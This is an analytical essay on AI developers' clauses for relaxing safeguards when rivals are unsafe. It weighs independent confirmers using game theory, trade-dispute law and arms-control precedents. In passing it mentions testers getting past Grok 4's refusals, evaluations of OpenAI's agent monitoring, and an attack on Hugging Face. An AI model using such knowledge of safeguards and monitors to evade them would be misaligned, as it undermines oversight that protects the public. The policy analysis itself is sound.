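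But a model can know a great deal of biology and still not meet the High threshold, which requires that it be able to help a novice create a threat. OpenAI said that month that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, and that it was applying the safeguards as a precaution. If OpenAI couldn't settle the question for its own product, an outsider was unlikely to settle it for Grok 4 in three weeks.

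Testers could show that the refusals of xAI's model were weak, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company for releasing it without documenting its safety tests. Outsiders could not see whether xAI monitored accounts or how it protected the weights. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published the results. The confirmer would therefore have been wrong to infer from the lack of a published report that xAI had done no testing.

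The effect on overall risk was the least certain. The confirmer would have known the price of Grok 4 and who could buy access, but not whether anyone dangerous had switched to it or what such a person could already get from other models.

On August 20, six weeks after the launch, xAI published a model card, a short report on the model's tests and protections. In it, xAI reported that Grok 4 did better than human experts on some biology tests and described filters against requests about biological and chemical weapons. This strengthened the case that Grok 4 had dangerous capabilities but weakened the case that it lacked adequate safeguards. A confirmer that had declared in July that xAI had no meaningful protections would have had to reconsider, although the results were xAI's own and the card did not establish which filters were running at the July 9 launch.

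In July, the right finding on Grok 4 was probably "not established", even though much of the public criticism of xAI was fair. OpenAI would then have kept its safeguards. If Grok 4 really was over the threshold and poorly protected at launch, the confirmer would have missed a trigger, but it could not have known this from public evidence alone.

### Unreleased models and the trouble with perplexity

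When a rival uses a model only internally, outsiders depend almost entirely on what it decides to publish. OpenAI has complained about being in this position. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman present the company's September pause in training as a safety decision it had to make without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. Outsiders also knew little about the pause. TechCrunch asked OpenAI to clarify whether it was still in force, according to Infocom, which relayed TechCrunch's report.

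OpenAI was not discussing section 4.3 there, but a company that doesn't know what standards its rivals follow can hardly confirm rigorously that those standards are inadequate. It may know enough about a particular public release, but the clause also covers systems that a rival has developed but not released.

OpenAI wants laboratories to compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are often shorter than a word, and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gave the N tokens that actually appeared in a text probabilities p₁ to p_N, its log-perplexity is −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + … + ln p_N). A lower figure means better prediction. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking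 results in mathematics. He proposes that developers agree on limits based partly on this measure and not exceed them until they can monitor their models better.

A common measure would help a confirmer judge whether a rival's unreleased model was close to the invoking developer's. But Pachocki admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories, because they use different test texts and train on different data. Microsoft's AI chief also says the laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI calculated its figures on its own internal code, which other companies cannot use to test their models. Outsiders cannot verify the figures either, Infocom notes. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that no figures from other laboratories are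 available.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving it a total log probability of −760. One company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and reports an average loss of 0.76 per token. The other splits it into 900 and reports 0.84. Tokenization alone produces this difference, which is more than half the gap between GPT-4 and OpenAI's mathematical model.

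Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion. A confirmer could also write a new test text, keep it secret, and supervise each company as it runs its model on the text. The companies would have to cooperate, because a public interface usually doesn't give access to the model as it was before later training, or to the probabilities needed for the calculation.

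Perplexity would still leave out much of what matters. Pachocki acknowledges that it does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. As thezvi observes, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on OpenAI's own graph, although almost three years of progress separate them. A rival's model could therefore score no better than an old one and be far more dangerous. Perplexity also gives no information about safeguards.

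### When the best-informed assessor cannot talk

Outside assessors may already know whether a rival's system is dangerous and poorly safeguarded. METR has examined internal models from several developers, and embedded assessors see records that no competitor will see. But they get this access by promising confidentiality. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will give its complete findings, including those about internal models that it may not publish, to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce learned that one of those models was dangerous and poorly safeguarded, it could tell that committee but not Anthropic.

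If an assessor broke its promise of confidentiality, no developer would let it in again. It would be better for the rival to agree in advance that the assessor may tell the invoking developer only whether the trigger was met.

The idea has a precedent in nuclear arms control. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on equipment to check sealed containers of weapons material without revealing secret designs. The equipment would measure, for example, whether the plutonium in a container exceeded an agreed mass, and inspectors would see only a pass or fail light. The three parties developed the method but never put it into routine use. The method requires everyone to agree beforehand on what counts as a pass, which is much easier for a mass of plutonium than for "comparable safeguards".

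A bare yes would also be insufficient for OpenAI's clause. OpenAI can't show that it is still more protective than the rival if it only knows that the rival lacked adequate safeguards. It also can't judge the effect on overall risk without knowing whether the rival's filters stop 80% of dangerous requests or none. The confirmer could assess OpenAI's proposed new safeguards and report whether they would still be more protective than the rival's. This would reveal a little more about the rival, but not how its protections work.

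A "no" by itself could mean either that the rival's safeguards were adequate or that the confirmer couldn't find out. The confirmer should also be able to answer "not established", so that a rival can't appear safe by keeping its records closed.

Even one-word answers can reveal secrets if there are enough of them. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 1,024 possibilities, so OpenAI could learn a lot about a rival's model by asking about one threshold after another. The confirmer would have to limit the number of requests and refuse those that seemed intended to extract secrets. It would also have to be careful about publishing a yes, because that would draw attackers' attention to the rival's model. OpenAI could delay its own public acknowledgement to give the rival a short time to fix the problem.

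### Whether refusing access should count against a rival

A rival with good safeguards has a reason to cooperate. If the confirmer finds that they are good, OpenAI has to keep its own, and the rival doesn't lose customers to cheaper or less restrictive OpenAI products. A rival with poor safeguards would also like OpenAI to keep its safeguards, and under the current wording it gets this result by saying nothing. OpenAI might therefore want the confirmer to treat a refusal of access as evidence that the rival's safeguards are poor.

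In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a well-known economic argument for inferring poor quality from silence. It assumes that sellers know the quality of their goods and can prove it at no cost. If buyers assume that silent sellers have goods of average quality, every seller above the average will disclose. The remaining silent sellers are then worse on average, so buyers lower their estimate, and the better sellers in that group now want to disclose too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst seller has no reason to disclose. If the same thing happened among AI developers, a confirmer could safely infer poor safeguards from silence.

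Inferring a developer's level of protection from its silence works much less well when disclosure harms the developer. Suppose developers' levels of protection are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a developer's benefit equals the confirmer's estimate of its level. A developer that opens its records loses c, because it might lose trade secrets, so one with level t gets t − c. If everyone below t stays silent, the confirmer estimates their average level at t/2. A developer at level t is indifferent between opening its records and staying silent when t − c = t/2, so t = 2c.

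If c is 0.1, only developers below 0.2 stay silent, and the confirmer is right to think badly of them. If c is 0.3, everyone below 0.6 stays silent. If "comparable" means 0.5 or higher, one in six of those silent developers would have adequate safeguards, and a finding against them would be a false trigger. If c is 0.5, no developer has a reason to cooperate, and half of the silent developers have adequate safeguards. These numbers are invented, but frontier developers do guard their secrets closely, and a leak to a competitor could harm them more than they would benefit from the competitor keeping its safeguards.

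Unravelling also requires everyone to know that the developer has the evidence. A smaller company might not have tested its model against OpenAI's thresholds, and so have nothing to show. A Chinese company might refuse to open its records to an American agency whatever they contained. xAI had test results in July 2025 but took six weeks to publish them, and they included some evidence in its favour.

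Trade law allows adverse inferences from a refusal to cooperate. Under the World Trade Organization's rules on dumping (roughly, exporting goods below their normal price), if an exporter withholds information, the importing country's investigators may rely on the facts available, and the exporter may end up worse off than if it had cooperated. The exporter bears most of the cost, in higher duties on its goods. But if OpenAI relaxed its safeguards because a rival had refused access, the rival would lose a commercial advantage and the public would face more risk.

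The invoking developer could also use an adverse inference to manufacture a pretext, by demanding source code and customer data that no sensible competitor would hand over and then citing the refusal. At a minimum, the confirmer should decide what to ask for, ask for no more than it needs, and offer the rival a choice of assessors without ties to its competitors.

A single silent competitor is enough to keep Anthropic's commitment to match safe competitors from binding, so silence already has much the same effect as an adverse inference. This gives a well-protected competitor a reason to be open about its safeguards, but that achieves nothing if another competitor stays silent.

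A narrower rule seems better for OpenAI's clause. A rival that refuses reasonable access should lose the right to rely on safeguards it won't show. If testers got past the model's refusals and the rival claimed that secret monitoring would have caught them, the confirmer could disregard the claim. But denying access should not substitute for missing evidence of capability or overall risk. Under this rule, a confirmer in July 2025 could have treated Grok 4's visible protections as its only ones if xAI had declined to describe the rest, but would still have needed proof that the model could help a novice.

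The rule would almost never produce a positive finding about a model in internal use, because there would be no outside tests for the refusal to supplement. The part of section 4.3 on a rival's unreleased systems is therefore probably unusable unless the rival consents, an insider talks, or a public body that can demand records shares what it finds.

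## Whether a second finding reduces mistakes and pretexts

A developer judging a rival will sometimes be wrong, and so will a confirmer. Requiring both to agree before safeguards may come down lets fewer false triggers through, but it also leads to more missed triggers, because either body can block a correct claim. Nobody has real figures for how often either would err, but invented figures can illustrate what the trade-off depends on.

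### An illustrative calculation

Suppose rivals release 100 systems, and 10 of these releases meet the trigger. The invoking developer recognises 9 of the 10 (90%) and wrongly flags 18 of the other 90 (20%). Acting alone, it would relax its safeguards 27 times and be right 9 times. It is wrong so often, despite being fairly accurate, because most releases don't meet the trigger.

If a confirmer then examines the 27 claims, agreeing with 80% of the correct ones and 10% of the mistaken ones, and its errors are independent of the developer's, on average 9 triggers remain, of which 7.2 are justified. The justified share rises from a third to 80%, but the number of missed triggers also rises, from 1 to 2.8.

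The confirmer has prevented 16.2 false triggers but caused 1.8 extra missed ones, a ratio of nine to one. Ignoring any harm from the delay, confirmation is therefore worthwhile unless a missed trigger does more than nine times as much harm as a false one.

The developer and the public may disagree about that. In the earlier example of an attacker choosing between two systems, relaxing safeguards on a mistaken finding raised the attacker's chance of getting help from 28% to 60%. A missed trigger would not raise that chance. It would cost the developer revenue and might deny defenders a less restricted tool, but for the public that is probably not nine times as bad as a mistaken finding. A company that bears little of the damage from an attack could easily conclude the opposite.

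The ratio also depends on how common real triggers are. If 50 of the 100 releases met the trigger, the same confirmer would prevent 9 false triggers and add 9 missed ones, so it would be worthwhile only if a false trigger did more harm than a missed one. Real triggers may be common among open-weight models, since the UK institute found that these models follow closely behind closed ones in cyber ability. The case for confirmation is stronger for closed models from companies that usually protect their products.

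Together, the developer and the confirmer detect 72% of real triggers and wrongly flag 2% of other releases. The developer probably couldn't do as well alone by applying a stricter standard, because the confirmer brings new information. Suppose the strength of the developer's evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for releases that meet the trigger and one for those that don't. A standard strict enough to cut the developer's wrong flags to 2% would then let it detect only about 53% of real triggers.

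But detecting 80% of real triggers would be difficult for a confirmer. The finding has four parts (capability, safeguards, release and overall risk). If a confirmer recognised each part correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, it would confirm only 41% of real triggers. To reach 80% overall, it would need to recognise each part correctly about 95% of the time.

Anthropic's commitment to match safe competitors is even more sensitive to this, because it takes effect only if every relevant competitor passes. Suppose there are five competitors, all safe, and Anthropic recognises each one's safety 90% of the time. It would conclude that all five were safe 59% of the time. If a confirmer that recognises safety 80% of the time also had to agree about each one, the commitment would take effect only 19% of the time.

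### When both make the same mistake

All of this assumes that the developer's and confirmer's errors are independent. If the confirmer instead repeats the developer's result half the time and judges for itself the other half, 18 triggers remain, and fewer than half of them are justified.

| Illustrative case | Triggers found | Justified | False | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 27 | 9 | 18 | 1 |
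| Independent confirmer | 9 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Confirmer that copies half the time | 18 | 8.1 | 9.9 | 1.9 |

The ratio of prevented false triggers to added missed ones is still nine to one, because copying halves both. But the benefit is half as large, while the fees and delay are probably about the same. Members of the public who believed the confirmer was independent would also think 80% of confirmed triggers were justified, when the true figure was 45%.

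The developer and the confirmer can make the same mistake without copying each other. They may read the same published test results and try the same known jailbreaks, and neither may be able to see how the rival monitors its accounts. In July 2025 both would have judged Grok 4 without the information about filters that xAI published in August. If both had found against xAI, the second finding would have added very little. They could also share errors by using the same AI model to sort the evidence. They may have to use AI for this work, as METR and Redwood did for much of their analysis of the Hugging Face attack.

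The confirmer can reduce the overlap by choosing its own tests and writing down a provisional finding before it reads the developer's. Access to the rival's records would help more, since the developer doesn't have them.

Someone could also measure the overlap by giving both bodies a set of older systems whose status is known. With the error rates above, independent bodies should both wrongly flag about 2% of the systems that don't meet the trigger. If they both wrongly flag 11%, the confirmer is in effect copying half the time. The set would have to be fairly large to distinguish these rates, and neither body could know the answers beforehand.

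### Claims the developer doesn't believe

The calculation also assumed that the developer screens out most bad claims before it brings them. A developer that wanted to relax its own safeguards could claim that all 100 releases met the trigger. The independent confirmer would approve 17 of these claims, which is far better than letting the developer act on all 100, but 9 of the 17 approvals would be mistakes. Deterring pretexts requires that the developer lose something when a claim fails.

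As a second illustration, suppose relaxation is worth 10 to the developer, in whatever units measure its profits and reputation. A false claim passes 10% of the time, and if it fails, the confirmer says so publicly and the developer loses c. The expected value of bluffing is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9c, which is negative once c exceeds about 1.1, or about a ninth of what the developer stands to gain. An honest developer with a correct claim would hardly be deterred, because its claim passes 80% of the time and is worth bringing until c reaches 40.

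If the confirmer keeps its refusals confidential, c is close to zero and a developer loses almost nothing by bluffing. The confirmer should therefore publish its refusals, even if it withholds most of its reasons to protect the rival's secrets.

Outright bluffs are probably less common than claims that a company half believes. If the developer thinks there is a probability q that the trigger was met, its claim passes with probability 0.1 + 0.7q. A developer interested only in the payoff will bring the claim when q is greater than (0.9c − 1)/(7 + 0.7c), where c is the penalty. It needs to be only a third sure if c is 5, and 57% sure if c is 10. For it to wait until it was 95% sure, c would have to be about 33. A penalty that stops bluffing can therefore leave the confirmer with many weak claims. A very high penalty would discourage those too, but it would punish honest mistakes harshly, and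 a cautious company might stop bringing correct claims.

The verdict "not established" makes unfounded claims harder to deter, because it implies no dishonesty and a company can easily accept it. One way to discourage such claims somewhat is to publish each developer's record. A single claim that is not established proves little, but eight out of nine would look bad.

A developer is more likely to get a false claim confirmed if it can choose among confirmers. Suppose it can try three whose errors are independent, and loses c only if all three refuse. A false claim then passes 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³), and c must exceed about 3.7 to deter bluffing. If the developer knows that one confirmer is lenient and approves 40% of false claims, it can ask only that one, and c must exceed 6.7. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies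 that rated them, and an agency that was too strict could lose the work to another.

The same three confirmers would be very useful if two of them had to agree. A false claim would then pass only 2.8% of the time, and a correct one about 90% of the time. Both rates are better than a single confirmer's, though this rule requires three investigations. The only difference from the previous rule is whether the developer can ignore refusals. To prevent that, the developer should have to register a request before any confirmer starts work, and somebody else should assign the case. The first result should stand unless new evidence appears.

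Shared errors change this calculation too. If all three confirmers always made the same mistakes, the developer would gain nothing by trying a second and a third, but a majority vote among them would be no more accurate than one confirmer alone.

Deterring a bluff also doesn't guarantee that the developer will keep its safeguards. It can amend its framework instead, as Anthropic did. If criticism for amending reduces its payoff by 6, it still gains 4. It would then bluff first and amend later if c were below about 0.7, and otherwise amend straight away. In that case, the confirmer would have prevented a false accusation against a rival, and the public would see an open change of policy, but the developer would still relax its safeguards.

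### How one mistake can spread

Developers will judge each other's releases many times. Economists study such situations as repeated games, in which the same players repeatedly face similar choices and can respond to what others did before. Much of this work concerns cartels and trade agreements, where participants promise restraint but can't fully see whether others are keeping the promise.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel that has to police itself when demand is uncertain. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, so it can't tell whether a low price comes from cheating or weak demand. Whenever the price falls below a set level, the firms compete fully for a period. In equilibrium no firm cheats, so every price war results from weak demand. The firms still start these price wars because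 cheating would be profitable if they stopped reacting to low prices.

A relaxation trigger could have similar results even though developers don't intend it as a punishment. If the invoking developer lowers its safeguards after a careless rival does, the rival loses the advantage it gained. In the first example, the developer acting alone relaxes after 90% of the releases that meet the trigger and 20% of those that don't, so a rival lowers the chance of relaxation by 70 percentage points by being careful. With an independent confirmer, the figures are 72% and 2%. The difference is still 70 points, so the rival has just as much reason to be careful, while the public faces a tenth as many false triggers.

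Noise is more dangerous here than in a cartel for three reasons. Each AI developer has its own evidence about its rivals, whereas cartel members all see the same price. Customers benefit from a price war, but lowering safeguards exposes the public to more risk. The cartel's price war also ends after a set time, while OpenAI's clause has no date for restoring the safeguards.

False triggers would also accumulate. If five releases don't meet the trigger, a developer acting alone has a 67% chance of wrongly flagging at least one, assuming its errors are independent across releases. With the confirmer, the chance is about 10%.

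A false trigger can also start a chain if a third company then cites OpenAI's reduced safeguards as its own trigger. Those safeguards would in fact be weaker, so even a good confirmer would have to approve the third company's claim. Confirmation is therefore most valuable for the first claim in the chain, where the confirmer might reasonably ask for stronger evidence.

### Pooling what each company has seen

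Developers could also tell each other what they have observed. Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, studied players who each receive a different private signal. Their main example is secret price cutting, in which a firm can't see a rival's prices but notices changes in its own sales. An AI developer might similarly notice that attackers it had been blocking had gone elsewhere. Kandori and Matsushima constructed equilibria in which players voluntarily report what they have seen, and proved "folk theorems", meaning roughly that players who are patient enough can sustain almost any arrangement that leaves all of them better off than their fallback.

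Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, found that players may do better by delaying their reports, because this can reduce the losses from deterring violations. He proved a folk theorem for three or more players and showed that two players can almost always get close to an efficient outcome. A confirmer could do something similar by collecting confidential observations from every developer and reviewing them together every few months, instead of reacting to each alarm.

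*Enforcing International Trade Agreements with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Park 2009) explains that players in these models have no reason to lie in their reports, because reporting doesn't affect their own payoffs, now or later. That assumption fails for relaxation triggers, since any developer with a relaxation clause could gain from a false report about a rival. The Frontier Model Forum would make a poor judge for the same reason. A developer with no such clause would be a better witness, though it might still want to damage a competitor, or prefer to keep quiet. Park doubts that such reporting would work well between countries, partly because a country unaffected by a violation would find it awkward to accuse another.

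### What a trade tribunal adds

A confirmer could help even if it knew no more than the developers. *Enforcing International Trade Agreements with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Park 2011), the published version of the same work, models two countries that may secretly raise barriers to each other's goods. Each country receives an imperfect private signal of what the other is doing and can respond openly with a tariff.

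Without a third party, each country has to be willing to start a punishment based on a signal that only it has seen. This limits the kinds of punishment they can use, and they will not reduce their hidden trade barriers as far as they could. When the World Trade Organization (WTO) announces its own finding, both countries see the same signal and, according to Park, can use a more efficient punishment, such as a minimal punishment of one side. In the 2009 version, he notes that this benefit doesn't require the WTO to be better informed than the countries. His numerical comparison suggests that the WTO's contribution is likely to be significant when the signals are fairly accurate. If findings of a violation are frequent enough, however, the best available punishment in his model includes a permanent tariff war.

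A public finding would show others why an AI developer had relaxed its safeguards. If OpenAI lowered its filters after a private investigation, Anthropic could not easily tell whether OpenAI was responding to a rival or cutting costs. If a confirmer announced its finding, Anthropic would know which. The confirmer could also name the protections the rival lacked, so that OpenAI's response went no further than the evidence justified.

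However, the countries Park discusses have agreed to restrain themselves, and a tariff hurts the violator. A rival AI developer may never have promised the invoking developer anything, and lowering safeguards, unlike imposing a tariff or a countermeasure, would mainly hurt the public.

*Trade skirmishes safeguards* (Beshkar, 2010) examines a clause that looks even more like a relaxation trigger. The "safeguards" in the title are temporary tariffs that a government may impose, despite its trade commitments, when a surge of imports seriously injures a domestic industry. Before 1995, the affected exporters could retaliate at once, but under the WTO's rules they may not retaliate unless a panel rejects the government's justification.

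In Beshkar's model, the government knows whether it faces a real emergency, and the panel identifies the truth with probability γ, between one half and one. The government imposes its tariff before the panel rules, so a false claim is unprofitable only if the gain from the tariff is no more than γ times the loss from retaliation. In the earlier example, with a gain of 10 and a 90% chance of rejection, the penalty would have to be at least 11.1, compared with 1.1 when the developer had to wait for approval. It is larger because a developer that relaxes first keeps its gain even if the confirmer rejects the claim. An order to reverse would recover part of the gain, and the sooner it came, the smaller the necessary penalty would be.

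Beshkar finds that governments prefer the panel system only if the panel is accurate enough. Below a certain accuracy, they do better with automatic retaliation under the old rules. At even lower accuracy, the best agreement under the new system would ignore the panel's rulings and set a single tariff for all circumstances. The counterpart for AI would be a framework with no relaxation trigger, which seems sensible if no competent confirmer is available.

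He also argues that in doubtful cases a very accurate panel should lean towards the government that invoked the clause, because it can allow more emergency tariffs without encouraging false claims, while an inaccurate panel should lean towards the complaining exporters. This supports putting the burden of proof on OpenAI, at least until a confirmer has shown that it can tell good claims from bad ones.

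A confirmer that developers like would not necessarily benefit the public. In Beshkar's model, governments care more about their protected industries than about consumers, and by that measure a good panel makes them better off. If consumers' interests count equally, the old rules are better, because the panel system leads governments to agree on higher tariffs in emergencies. Beshkar cautions that the model leaves out other forms of protection, which governments might use if emergency tariffs became too difficult. Similarly, a confirmer could make relaxation easier for AI developers to defend, and so more common or more extensive, but making the clause unusable could lead them to amend their frameworks instead.

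Two of Beshkar's assumptions fail badly here. In his model, exporters can retaliate against a government that invokes the clause falsely, but the people put at risk by a developer's weaker safeguards have no comparable response. Governments in the model also know whether their own claims are true. A developer is making a claim about someone else's system and may be sincerely wrong, so a penalty for rejected claims can't target dishonesty as precisely as it does in the model.

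### Why anyone would obey

A confirmer would probably have no power to punish. Medieval merchants may have faced the same problem with judges who had no authority outside their town. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models a judge who keeps a record of unpaid judgments. Before a deal, a trader pays to check the other's record. A trader who is then cheated can complain to the judge, who can award compensation. The judge can't force the cheat to pay, but if the cheat refuses, future partners will see the unpaid judgment and won't deal with him honestly.

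Take the profit from one honest deal as 1. Let α be the profit from cheating an honest partner, Q the cost of checking a record, C the cost of complaining, and δ the value of the next deal relative to this one. Paying an award of J costs the cheat f(J). The system keeps traders honest if

max(α − 1, f(C)) ≤ f(J) ≤ (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ).

The award must be large enough to make cheating unprofitable and complaining worthwhile, but paying it must cost the cheat no more than his future business is worth. In one example, cheating is seven times as profitable as an honest deal and checking a record costs a third of the profit, but the system still works if the discount factor δ is 0.9.

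For the same mechanism to work, an AI developer that ignored a confirmer would have to lose a lot of future business. Its customers would need to check the confirmer's record and leave. Many would have no reason to, since a model with looser filters refuses fewer of their requests. The people at risk from an attack often aren't customers, don't know that a false trigger exposed them, and can't claim compensation. Governments and insurers might do better, because a government can require a clean record for a contract and an insurer can charge a developer more for not having one.

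The model also assumes that the judge is honest and always discovers the truth. Milgrom and colleagues relax the assumption of honesty a little, and show that a judge can have a reason not to extort money from traders with clean records, because he would lose their business. They think it would be hardest to stop him from taking bribes to hide an unpaid judgment. A confirmer that depended on a company for access or repeat business would face a milder version of that temptation whenever the company wanted an unfavourable finding kept quiet.

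Their model was partly inspired by the Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade in the late twelfth and early thirteenth centuries. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, re-examined the history and concluded that public rather than private institutions enforced contracts there. This doesn't affect the model's mathematics, but it removes what might have been the best historical evidence that a judge who cannot use force can support large-scale trade.

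The WTO is a more recent test. Beshkar reports that by 2008 its dispute body had ruled in 135 cases and governments had complied with more than 80% of the rulings, although the body couldn't enforce them directly. But that success depended on powerful members' continued support. According to McDaniel's *Reviving Trade Justice* (2024), the United States began blocking the appointment of appeal judges in 2017, citing judicial activism and sovereignty, and since December 2019 there have been too few judges to hear new appeals. She describes an alternative arbitration arrangement as viable but in need of more members. A large AI developer could similarly disable a confirmer by withdrawing its money, models or staff after an unwelcome decision.

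### Iraq, 2002–2003

In November 2002, the UN Security Council sent inspectors back into Iraq and gave the country a final opportunity to prove that it had disarmed. The American and British governments already believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to acquire nuclear ones, so the inspectors provided something like a second finding on a claim that could lead to war.

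UN inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections in Iraq in under four months. On March 7, 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear weapons programme. He also said that documents describing Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, had found no stockpiles but could not yet rule them out. He asked for more time and expected to need months rather than years. The invasion began less than two weeks later. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had no such stockpiles at the time and had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

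The inspections worked well as a check on mistakes. Blix had at first suspected that Iraq was hiding weapons, but he and ElBaradei could send people to look. The agreement between American and British intelligence was a much weaker check, because both countries' claims about mobile biological laboratories relied heavily on the same Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence had questioned.

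The inspections failed to restrain the United States and Britain. The Council's resolution didn't clearly settle who would decide whether Iraq had breached it, and the two governments maintained that they needed no further decision. How far their leaders believed their own claims is still in dispute, but sincere or not, nothing obliged them to wait for Blix, and they acted before the inquiry was finished. Their reputations suffered considerably, but mostly after the invasion, when the damage could no longer affect the decision. The penalty c in the bluffing example deters a developer only if it expects the penalty and takes it seriously beforehand.

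The inspectors did influence other countries. The United States and Britain failed to get a second resolution authorising force, and several allies refused to take part. A confirmer that could not stop OpenAI might similarly affect how regulators, customers and other developers responded to the company.

An inspection is more likely to correct a mistaken accusation when the accuser would rather be proved wrong. In 1998, the United States suspected that North Korea was building a nuclear plant inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri, which would have violated an agreement that Washington wanted to keep. American inspectors visited in May 1999 and found empty tunnels that were poorly suited to such a plant. The agreement survived for several more years. The inspectors worked for the accusing government, so the case provides little evidence about whether independent inspectors do better, but it shows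 that access can correct an honest mistake.

### The INF treaty, 2014–2019

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles.

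No outside body could rule on either complaint. The treaty's commission for disputes consisted of the parties and could not decide against one of them. Regular on-site inspections had ended in 2001. The two governments argued for almost five years, and in February 2019 both suspended their obligations. The treaty ended on August 2. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned.

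The American claim was probably correct. NATO governments endorsed it, and the Dutch government said it had confirmed the violation with its own intelligence. But each side accused the other of a breach, and the public had to decide which government to believe. An impartial ruling on both complaints would have made it harder for Russia to present them as equivalent, or would have shown that the United States also had something to correct.

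A confirmer could not have checked the American accusation just by inspecting the missile. In January 2019, Russia displayed the missile's launch container and said that the missile had a range of 480 kilometres, just under the 500-kilometre limit. The United States considered the display worthless and said that Russia had tested the missile at well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and at shorter distances from a mobile one. Its evidence was flight data that it was reluctant to publish in full, because doing so could have revealed how it collected the data. A developer might similarly have good evidence about a rival that it could not show to anyone without exposing an employee or a source.

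Even a clear ruling might not have saved the treaty. American officials also complained that it bound the United States while leaving China free to build the same missiles. They evidently believed the accusation against Russia, so it was not a pretext, but they had another reason to want to leave the treaty. A confirmer could have determined whether the missile broke the limit. If it had found a violation, the United States would have been entitled to respond, whatever its other motives, and Russia would still have had to decide whether to give up the missile.

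## What the delay costs and how procedures can limit it

The American and Russian governments argued about one missile for almost five years. An AI developer wanting to respond to a rival's release would say it has a few weeks. No confirmer exists, so nobody has measured how long one would take, but outside evaluators' published findings about particular systems and incidents give some idea.

### How long outside findings have taken

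CAISI now publishes its findings much faster than it used to. In September 2025, it reported on three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the newest of which had been available for 40 days. The following spring, CAISI (2026) reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro a week after its release, and in July UK AISI / CAISI (2026) did the same for Kimi K3.

| Subject | Evaluator | Time from release or incident to publication | Did it cover safeguards? |
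|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 and V3.1 | CAISI | 125 and 40 days | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | 36 days | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | 7 days | No |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 31 days | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI / CAISI | 7 days | Only for cyber misuse |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI | Over three weeks | No, the classifiers were off |
| Attack on Hugging Face | METR and Redwood | About six weeks | No |
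| OpenAI's monitoring of its agents | METR and Redwood | 72 days after testing ended | Yes, for internal use |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Outside reviewers | 30 days from receipt (requested) | Yes, Anthropic's own |

The two seven-day reports were fast partly because they were narrow. The V4 Pro report covers capability and cost. The Kimi K3 report covers only cyber, and because of how the model was hosted, the institutes based its overall cyber score on one 41-task benchmark. They called the assessment preliminary. None of the evaluators in the table had to decide whether a system met another developer's threshold, which would have taken longer.

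Testing is often not the slowest step. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 after 22 days and published it nine days later. METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring for three weeks, and a public summary followed ten weeks later. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do. Letting the confirming body publish without permission from a minister or the rival would save more time than speeding up its tests.

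Even a short wait can prevent a serious mistake. According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its benchmarks, some of which were not public, before it saw any results. It found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. A developer that relied on the launch-day figures would have overestimated its rival's progress by about six months.

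### The seven-week yardstick

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one index of model capability. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models then led in turn between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

Suppose a developer's response to a rival's release is useful for only 49 days, and each day of delay removes an equal share of its value. A finding that takes d days then leaves 1 − d/49 of the value. A two-week finding leaves 71%, a 30-day finding leaves 39%, and a 60-day finding leaves nothing. A finding as fast as the Kimi K3 report (7 days) would leave 86%, and one as fast as METR's report on the Hugging Face attack (42 days) would leave 14%.

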